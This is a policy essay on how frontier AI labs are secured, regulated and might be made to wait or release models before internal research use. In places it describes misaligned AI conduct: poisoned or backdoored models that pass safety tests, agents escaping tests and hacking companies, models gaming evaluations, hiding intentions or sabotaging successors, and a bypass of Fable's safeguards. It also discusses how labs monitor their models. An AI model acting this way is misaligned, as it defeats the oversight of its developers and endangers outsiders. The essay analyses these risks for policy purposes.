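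Competition gives labs reasons to spend too little on security. Acharya and Delaney say that security level 5 would be too expensive for any single company, and that measures such as cutting computers off from outside networks could slow its research. Some security work also helps competitors, such as fixing a bug in software that all the labs use. A lab with a long lead can more easily accept the delay, though it also has more to lose if the measures fail.

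An intruder could do as much harm by altering a model as by copying it. In a 2023 study that Acharya and Delaney cite, researchers changed a model's behaviour by adding as few as 100 "poisoned" examples to its training data. A year later, researchers built models that passed safety tests but misbehaved under particular conditions. If a lab used such a model to train the next one, every later version could inherit the fault. Labs that build their models separately could compare a suspicious model with one from another lab, but this would be less useful if the followers had trained their models on the leader's outputs.

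### Abuse of power by insiders

An executive who wants to misuse a company usually needs help from employees, who may object or leave written evidence. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to a new AI that can do the employees' work. They might start with harmless requests and gradually turn to pursuing their own goals. Someone who controlled the AI's standing instructions could tell it to always act in their interest. Limiting access to a small group makes leaks less likely, but it also removes many of the people who could have stopped the misuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* applies the same reasoning to the takeover of a government.

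Outsiders might not notice the company's growing power, because an intelligence explosion based on better software wouldn't need a new data centre or a large order of chips. Stix and colleagues give the example of a lab whose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year. If automation raised that to nine times, the lab would make a year's normal progress in six months. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it means the lab is moving twice as fast. That doubling is close to METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall speed-up, which the public knows about only because Anthropic chose to give METR access.

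Kokotajlo used to think the best protection was for good people to build the most powerful AI first. He now expects that even good people would be tempted to abuse it. For example, a lab's leaders might fear that if they gave up power they would be put on trial for earlier reckless decisions, and ask their AI how to avoid that. They would also have a reason to involve the president early, since the president would then be more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor than to heed the warning.

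The usual argument for concentration is that a government can supervise three labs more easily than three thousand, which is true if the government isn't itself part of the problem. Buterin thinks the greatest danger comes from armed forces and the companies that work closely with them, which safety rules normally exempt. Wider access to AI could help courts, journalists and opposition parties keep up with the people they are supposed to check. But someone who thinks a coup is much less likely than a rogue AI or an engineered pandemic could reasonably accept more concentrated power to prevent either of those.

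### Letting more people check the work

Kokotajlo proposes a compromise that spreads knowledge of the AI without spreading the AI. The lab would keep the weights secret but tell the public what its best internal models can do. It would publish a safety case, a written argument that the models don't endanger the public, and let its employees criticise it openly. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the lab is using. Kokotajlo thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into studying the models and checking the safety case. In terms of the earlier table, the proposal adds many inspectors but no labs.

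He admits that some dangerous people would learn about new abilities sooner, but thinks labs and governments exaggerate this cost. China would probably find out through spying anyway, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than the US Congress did. This argument is weaker for domestic competitors, which don't have a state's spies. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence because it might have helped such competitors. Bostrom considers it clearly good to share safety methods if this doesn't reveal too much else. He expects mixed effects from sharing what the AI can do, because governments could prepare better but rivals might race harder.

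METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a small version of this scrutiny. Ten thousand researchers with access to the models would find much more, but an attacker would also have many more accounts to break into.

Kokotajlo acknowledges that the same few people would still make the final decisions under his plan. They would hear from many more critics first, but they would also need time to act on what the critics found. If an outside researcher discovers a flaw that takes six months to fix, a lab that is only three months ahead still has to choose between fixing it and keeping its lead.

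## How do governments limit the spread of models and research capability?

Governments can limit who uses advanced AI by restricting exports of model weights, remote access to models, sales of chips, or the release of new models. Until 2026 the United States mostly relied on restricting chips. That did little to limit research services, because a lab can sell its AI researchers' work to a customer abroad without exporting any chips or weights.

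### What each control reaches

US export law mainly concerns things that cross a border, such as a machine, a blueprint or a computer program. A lab that copies its model's weights to a data centre abroad has clearly exported them. But when a foreign customer sends questions to a model in Virginia, only text crosses the border. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

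This also weakens controls on chips, because a foreign company that can't buy advanced chips may be able to rent them. According to Timewell, a Japanese website, the department confirmed in 2009 that companies renting out computing power don't have to ask a customer's nationality. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill meant to close this gap, has passed the House of Representatives twice and stalled in the Senate both times.

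| What the government restricts | Research services sold abroad | Open-weight models | The lab's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports of weights | Not affected if the weights stay at home | Hard to restrict after publication | Affects only foreign staff |
| Remote access | Directly affected | Not affected | Affects only foreign staff |
| Exports of chips | Customers can run fewer experiments | Foreign users can run fewer copies | Not affected at home |
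| Release | Delayed or blocked | Affected only before publication | Usually not affected |

The table includes foreign staff because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law may treat this as an export to that person's home country. Employees who work directly with a model's weights probably receive technology in this sense. A strict export control could therefore stop a lab's foreign researchers from using its best model.

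### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration tried to control both chips and model weights in its last week in office. On January 13, 2025, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced the AI Diffusion Framework (BIS, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework*, 2025). The framework limited how many advanced chips some countries could buy and required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models.

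The restriction applied to closed models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The $150,000 machine that Drexler used as a yardstick in 2019 would need about 3,200 years to do that many.

Open-weight models were exempt, which makes sense because a licence can't restrict weights that anyone can already download. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing*, a law firm's summary of the rule, another exemption let labs send weights to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in an allied or partner country. A company from elsewhere therefore couldn't qualify just by opening an office in London.

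Companies had until May 15 to comply with the framework, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the framework, which it said had "stifled American innovation", so we have almost no evidence of how well it would have worked. It would have affected where labs could put copies of their models, but a lab could still have kept its weights in the United States and sold research to customers abroad.

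### What a compute threshold misses

The framework would also have missed many later models. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's training data on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models set new performance records.

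The strongest models may still have used more computation. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates how much computation large models take to train, suggests in a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Fable 5 may have needed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If so, the framework would have covered the model that most worried the US government in June. But Nesov also thinks that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so that a lab could now train an equally good model with about 10²⁶ operations.

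Training compute used to be a better guide to a model's capability, according to Epoch AI. When the EU drafted its AI Act, which sets a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, 90–99% of that compute went into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Labs now get much of their improvement from later training and from data that other models produce. For example, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's AECI.

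A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Many of these will be ordinary models from companies with plenty of chips, while a more efficient lab might build a more dangerous model that stays below the threshold.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the American training compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers because it trains its models more efficiently. The tenfold cut would offset about two and a half years of progress in algorithms at the average pace since 2019, but only about fifteen months if automated research doubled that pace.

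McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research. A threshold on single training runs can't measure that speed. A lab's agents could run thousands of small experiments, each far below the threshold, that together improve its next model more than a larger training run would.

Compute limits also matter for international agreements. The writer backslashN worries that some proposals let countries share better training methods on the assumption that inspectors will monitor every computer cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less computing than expected, someone could train one on a smaller, unmonitored cluster.

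### June 2026

In June, the US government began to control access to models and their release directly. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, gave agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for "covered frontier models". Developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, drawing on classified tests of their hacking abilities.

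Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. On June 12 the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to let any foreign national, including those on its own staff, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for all customers.

Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way round Fable's safeguards against helping hackers, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic replied that no developer could currently make a model completely resistant to such tricks, and that Fable's safeguards were much better than those on any earlier model. But Anthropic itself had judged the version without these safeguards too dangerous for the public, so the government had good reason to worry if the safeguards were easy to get round.

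Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior administration official blamed the controls on Anthropic's response to the vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust in the company.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* quotes reporting that Sam Altman had told staff that officials would approve customers one at a time. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards.

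The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic on June 30, after the company made security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 came back the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had also cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

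*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the ban was hard to sustain because similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may have added to the pressure to lift it, but the government was restricting OpenAI's closest equivalent at the same time. Anthropic's new commitments explain the reversal at least as well.

### Does this amount to licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. Conner points out that outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers, who can see it, or whether companies may still share their models with other governments.

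Conner sets out the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The administration influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it first, and when the public can have it. After seeing Anthropic lose its best product overnight, another company would be unlikely to treat a government request as optional. Conner also worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back one company's model while approving its competitor's.

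The administration officially describes the framework as voluntary. The executive order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. Just Security argued that the president couldn't lawfully impose such a system without existing legal authority or a new law from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

The Commerce Department relied on export law instead, but that legal basis is also doubtful. The department had to treat a conversation with a model as a "release" of the underlying technology. Harvard Law Review calls this a strained reading, because the user sees only the answer, not the weights or code. The department's own rules don't count potential access to a technology as a release.

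The deemed-export rule doesn't cover software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from it to the original code. The Commerce Department could still argue that an AI model's answers are exports because customers can use distillation to extract part of the model's ability from them, but that argument seems weak given how the rule treats software. If a court accepted it, American labs might need a licence to sell research services to any foreign customer.

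A company sued over the order on June 23, and the department lifted it a week later. By then the administration had withdrawn the Diffusion Framework, which would have given Commerce a clearer legal category for model weights. That category still would not have settled whether paid access was an export.

Conner's description is more convincing than the official one. The labs probably need permission in practice, even if the law doesn't require it, and they lack the published criteria and right of appeal that usually come with a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion, so the criticism doesn't come only from the administration's political opponents.

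### Distillation and open weights

One aim of the June order is to protect American intellectual property from theft, but labs still do much of the work of preventing distillation. The Chinese labs that Anthropic accuses of distillation got around its refusal to sell Claude in China, so another sales ban wouldn't stop them unless someone could identify the real customers.

Identity checks would help, but they would make the service less convenient for everyone and could exclude legitimate foreign researchers. Neither identity checks nor chip controls solve the underlying problem that a research service has to give its customers useful answers.

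Open-weight models are much harder to control. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, since downloading a model is free but running thousands of copies takes a lot of computing power.

Some people expect the United States to ban Chinese open-weight models. Mowshowitz thinks a ban could stop most use of them, because companies with American operations would obey. It couldn't stop a determined person from running one at home or renting a server in China. Andrew Curran, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects restrictions on Chinese models because delays to American models would let Chinese ones catch up and win customers from American labs. Mowshowitz is less sure and thinks the government cares more about keeping dangerous models away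 from foreigners.

In June, both believed that Chinese models were about nine months behind. On that estimate, a two-month delay to American releases would still leave a seven-month lead. But by more recent figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind closed models on public sale when it came out, so a two-month delay would have left American companies just a few days ahead of it. The lead in hacking ability, which the government's tests measure, is longer, at six to seven months. American labs might therefore lose many customers because of a delay before it did much damage to security.

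### The European Union and China

Since August 2, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

The European Commission's power over models still inside a lab is less certain. The Commission reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models after agents escaped from tests and hacked other companies. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's exemption for research covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations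 as soon as that month.

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, but the exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". That phrase seems to mean deliberate trials outside a laboratory, so it may not apply to these agents, which escaped from tests that were supposed to contain them, even if they broke into a real company.

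If the lawyers' reading is right, the exemption would cover much of the lag before a model's release. A lab could extend the exemption by delaying the release, and a model that never went on sale might stay exempt indefinitely. Starting to sell the model could be enough to make the same test subject to the Act.

China's planning agency said on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems' whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Such standards could apply to development as well as release. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published that month in the Communist Party journal Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

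So far this concern hasn't stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro the day after the planning agency's announcement. China therefore seems open to stricter safety rules while its companies keep publishing capable models, which helps them compete with American labs that sell only access.

### Holding back the release but not the research

Limits on releasing a model can increase the advantage of the lab they restrict. Curran disputed the claim that the limits on GPT-5.6 were a victory for safety, because OpenAI could train its next model just as fast as before. He expected the gap between public and internal models to widen steadily.

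Mowshowitz agrees that development would continue, but expects the public to stay a fixed amount behind if the delay stays the same length. That is right for the gap in months, but the gap in capability would grow if research kept speeding up.

For example, suppose a review lengthens Anthropic's average lag from two months to three. In the earlier rental model, customers with equal computing power would then be 22% behind instead of 15% at recent rates of progress. If progress became four times faster, they would be 63% behind instead of 49%.

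Mowshowitz points out that labs need the first few weeks for other launch work anyway, so a government review that started early enough might add no delay. The June order's 30 days are counted back from the model's release to outside partners, and the order doesn't stop a lab from using the model internally in the meantime. The government's tests also focus on hacking, so they might not cover a model whose main strength was AI research.

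A long delay in release would also cost a lab some of the revenue that pays for its research. Release controls would therefore eventually slow research by reducing the lab's income, but this is a roundabout way to control a dangerous model that is already in use.

### Which bills would reach inside the labs

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). None is law yet, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

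The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would most clearly cover AI companies' internal use of their models. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders, which could include actions during an internal test.

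Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That requirement alone would not stop the lab from using the model internally while it waited. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Under either bill, control over internal use would depend largely on whether the regulator could evaluate and block a model before release. Dario Amodei, by contrast, has proposed a waiting period before a lab can use a much stronger model to build the next one.

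None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally, but it relies on the 10²⁶ threshold. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the incident involving Hugging Face unregulated. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, would have required independent audits of frontier developers. It would have overridden state laws on AI development but preserved those on deployment, so states might have lost control over research inside the labs while keeping it over products.

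Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act immediately, most of its measures would not start for 18 months. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at twice its former pace. At that rate, a lab would make as much progress in those 18 months as it previously made in three years.

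## Should a lab have to release a model before using it to build the next one?

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing a model just before its release isn't enough, because the model can do harm while still inside the lab. Cars are different, and makers crash-test them before sale because most of the danger is to customers and other road users. People have since proposed several rules for AI models that haven't been released. The mildest would only require labs to describe their internal models, while the strictest would stop the leading lab from using its best model for frontier AI research.

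### Telling outsiders more

Charnock and colleagues sort what a lab should report about its internal models into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They weigh the benefits of disclosure in each category against the risks, since a description of a lab's best research methods could help its competitors. A lab could publish some of this information and put the rest in the private reports that laws such as California's SB 53 require.

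SB 53 covers risks from internal use and also requires large developers to publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on an AI Futures Project blog, lists this requirement among the policies that could delay releases. A lab that doesn't want to publish the report yet can keep the model internal for longer.

Other disclosure proposals don't depend on a release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have developers publish regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of the reports. Stix and colleagues want labs to test for scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, before they use a model internally. They suggest governments could offer labs energy and better security in exchange for information.

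Even an honest report might not tell outsiders much. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on safety tests only because its training taught it to game them. Outsiders would therefore learn more if they could use the model themselves.

### Access for chosen outsiders

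*Model access for third-parties* calls for "model access parity", meaning that safety researchers, auditors and similar groups could use the same models as a lab's staff. The list of groups is long, though it leaves out the general public, rival labs and governments. The author acknowledges that three to five of the listed groups might provide most of the benefit.

The essay gives five reasons why outsiders' access might be worse, starting with the most serious:

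1. The lab never releases its best model.
2. It releases the model months after its staff start using it.
3. The public version has safeguards that don't apply to staff.
4. Outsiders can't afford the model or run it as much as they need.
5. Staff can train the model further for particular tasks, but outsiders can't.

The author didn't expect safeguards to matter much, but several people who replied already had trouble with them. One said that safeguards against hacking were a "huge issue" for research on controlling AI. A METR employee wrote that always having to use Fable with its safeguards would make AI research ability much harder to measure. Apollo Research had no access to Fable without the limits on AI research. OpenAI, however, had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards so that METR could evaluate it before release.

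That kind of access may only allow outsiders to study the model. A safety group that also wants to use it for its own research needs permission to run it every day and far more computing power. The author thinks philanthropists could pay for this if labs charged no markup. Access parity would then help outsiders keep up with a lab's research, but it wouldn't slow the lab down.

### Making labs wait

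In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), includes a speed limit on self-improvement among five principles for legislation, though he calls a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. After training a new frontier model, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research. He compares this to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

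Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh.

Critics think two weeks is far too short. Häggström once compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says 85 would have been a fairer figure. If, as he supposes, Anthropic needed six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

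The delay could be shorter still, because research doesn't stop during the wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the simulation, the lab could keep using its previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. A 60-day wait before using each new one delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two.

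The earlier rental model gives another rough estimate. In that model, a customer does its research with AI that is δ years old. Under a waiting rule, the lab is in the same position with its own AI:

A′ = ρA(t − δ)

Without a wait, the lab's capability grows at rate ρ. With one, it settles at a lower rate g, where g = ρe^(−gδ). The table shows how much lower g is than ρ:

| Time before research use | ρ = 1 | ρ = 4 |
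|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4% | 13% |
| 60 days | 13% | 35% |
| 90 days | 18% | 43% |
| 150 days | 26% | 53% |

A wait slows the lab more when AI is improving faster, so Amodei's comparison with a control rod is apt. But at roughly the average pace since 2019 (ρ = 1), Anthropic's two-week wait would hardly slow the lab.

### Releasing the model first

Dwarkesh Patel supports Amodei's wait but wants the model to be on public sale during that time. Under his proposal, no lab could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use the model for at least 90 days. If preparing the launch took two months, the total delay would be about 150 days, as in the last row of the table.

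Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, proposes a simpler rule, under which labs could use only publicly released models for their own research and development. He adds no waiting period after release, so the rule would delay labs only for as long as the launch took. He admits this wouldn't slow progress enough by itself, but says it would let the public watch an intelligence explosion as it happened and wouldn't cost the labs much revenue.

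Both rules would address a weakness in the government's 2026 release controls, which delayed models' release to customers but mostly let labs keep using them for research. Under a release-first rule, a government that blocked a model's launch would also block its use in research. Labs would also have more reason to release promptly, which Patel expects them to need because their commercial incentives increasingly favour keeping their best models to themselves. But every week spent on safeguards before a launch would also delay the next model, so a lab in a close race might be tempted to skimp on safeguards.

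*Beware delaying public deployment* also argues for releasing a model before using it for AI research, at least once models can do nearly all of that research. An AI that builds its successor can shape the successor's goals, so by the time the public gets a dangerous model, it may be too late to intervene. The paper argues that it would be better for an AI to make its first mistakes in lower-stakes settings.

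In June, Jeremy Howard suggested a stricter rule for any lab that says it wants to slow recursive self-improvement. Under this rule, the lab with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier research, but everyone else should have access to it (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*). Howard made the suggestion while criticizing the limits on Fable, and he would rather spread AI research than slow it.

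The frontier could still advance under this rule, though Howard says that "by definition" it wouldn't. The second-place lab could use the leader's model to build a better one. It would then become the leader and have to stop, and the first lab could use the new model to overtake it. No lab would stay far ahead for long. A lab might also hide its best results to avoid being ranked first.

### Too dangerous for the public, too dangerous for research?

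Patel's case depends heavily on the claim that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use in building its successor. He compares a lab that ignores this to someone who won't take a pit bull to the park because it might bite, but leaves it at home with a baby.

One objection to requiring release first is that selling a model and using it to build the next one carry different dangers. An AI that did whatever anyone told it would be dangerous to sell, because a few customers would ask for help making a virus, but trusted researchers might still use it safely to build the next model. A treacherous AI might summarise contracts for millions of customers without incident but sabotage the next model as soon as it had access to the training code.

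Patel replies that a lab has to solve all the problems of public release anyway before it can trust a model to build its successor. If the lab's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, he doesn't think they will catch a group of agents tampering with the next model's training data. That next model will also be able to do everything people feared the current one could do.

This is a good argument about monitoring, but it doesn't cover everything a public release needs. Public safeguards have to withstand millions of strangers, some of whom will try thousands of tricks. Inside a lab, nearly all users are employees, and the company can read every log and cut the model off from the internet. Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards, which showed that customers might misuse the model, but not that it would sabotage a successor. A model could therefore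 be unfit for sale and still reasonably safe to use for research.

However, this defence of internal use works only if labs supervise their models closely. Gioino quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers who study the risks of automated AI research, as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Before using an unreleased model for research, a lab should at least have to show that the extra supervision exists.

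AdamYedidia gives a weaker version of Patel's argument that avoids most of these problems. He argues that releasing a model publicly is less risky than using it to build the next one, though both are risky, and that a lab should take the smaller risk first. He doubts, though, that an uneventful public release would provide much evidence that a model is safe for self-improvement. A model that was hiding its intentions would have good reason to behave well with customers until it was given more important work.

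Releasing a model first may still increase the risk of misuse. *Beware delaying public deployment* says that delaying releases reduces misuse over weeks or months. The author is unsure whether this holds over one to five years, because early releases show people what the risks are and let more of them work on defences. A long delay followed by a sudden jump in the capabilities of public models could leave society less prepared. The author thinks current models pose little catastrophic risk, so the argument for releasing first would be weaker for a model that could reliably help an amateur make a pandemic virus.

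### What would count as research, and as release?

A regulator would have to decide what labs can't do with an unreleased model. Anthropic's 14-day wait, as quoted by Häggström, applies to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so its staff seem free to use a new model for safety research during that time. That exception is sensible, but the two kinds of research overlap. A tool that finds mistakes in training code could make the next model both safer and more capable. A lab could also try to avoid the wait by having the new model write training data for an older one, then using the improved older model for research.

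Defining what counts as a new model is difficult too. A lab could keep training an approved model until it was much better and still call it the same one. But if small updates counted as new models, the lab might always be waiting. A capability test would be better than relying on the model's name, though labs could learn to score just below the limit.

"Public" also needs a definition. A limited preview like that of GPT-5.6, with the government approving each customer, would hardly let the public see what the model could do. A lab might also sell a model at a price so high that almost nobody used it. The discussion of *Model access for third-parties* suggests asking whether PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns against AI development, could use the model. A lab would have no special reason to give that group access, so if PauseAI UK can buy the model, most people probably can.

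A public version with some uses blocked is a harder case. Patel would accept one that refuses frontier machine-learning research, so Anthropic could use Mythos internally if Fable were on sale. The public would learn roughly how capable the model was, and many customers would test its honesty. But they wouldn't test how it behaves when it helps build another AI, which is the use Patel considers most dangerous. Competitors wouldn't get the same research help either, so the rule would do less to prevent one company from pulling ahead.

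A lab could fill this gap by giving a few outside evaluators the version with no uses blocked. METR's stay at Anthropic suggests these evaluators could also examine records of how the lab used its models, though the lab would have to let them report violations. Without such inspections, outsiders could check when a model went on sale but not when the lab's agents started using it.

### What labs do with the spare computers

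A lab that can't use one model can put its computers to other work. In August, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and from August 7 it allowed work on the model only in more secure research environments. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. That increase made up for about 85% of the fall.

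These percentages also give Astra's share of the computing power before the fall. If Astra used a units and other models used b, then

0.172b = 0.85 × 0.592a

so b is about 2.9 times a, and Astra used roughly a quarter of the total. The total fell by only about 2%.

The figures cover one week and one kind of work, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI had already cut Astra's computing power after a security problem in July, and much of what remained was for testing new safeguards. The restrictions applied to experiments on Astra and didn't ban using it to assist with other research. Work on the other models might also have been less valuable, so the data don't show how much a waiting period would slow progress.

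They do show how quickly a lab can find other uses for its chips, which fits Gould and Bostock's finding that research continues during a wait. The lab could run more experiments with its older model and have the results ready for the new one to analyse as soon as the wait ended. A rule that also limited total research computing during the wait would slow the lab more, but it would be much stricter than anything Amodei or Patel has proposed.

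### Rivals that don't wait

A law would bind every lab in the country, so domestic competitors wouldn't gain the two weeks that Anthropic's voluntary wait gives them. Foreign labs could ignore both the law and the voluntary wait, and a release-first rule would also give them a model to copy during the wait. Unless some uses were blocked, a Chinese lab could use the new American model for its own research from the day it went on sale, through false accounts if necessary, while the company that built it had to wait another 90 days.

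Patel's exception for frontier research reduces this problem, but distillation would still pass on part of the model's ability. If Chinese labs stayed about two months behind public models, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its release, they could have a model with similar scores before an American lab could use its own model for research. The Chinese labs would still have fewer chips to run it on.

Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and supports the three bills Amodei recommends, including a Chip Security bill. This answer is convincing for a 14-day wait and probably for a 60-day one. It is weaker for a release-first rule that delays research by five months, because most estimates of the lead over open-weight models are shorter than that.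 The longer American labs must wait, the more such a rule depends on chip controls or on an agreement that China would also follow.
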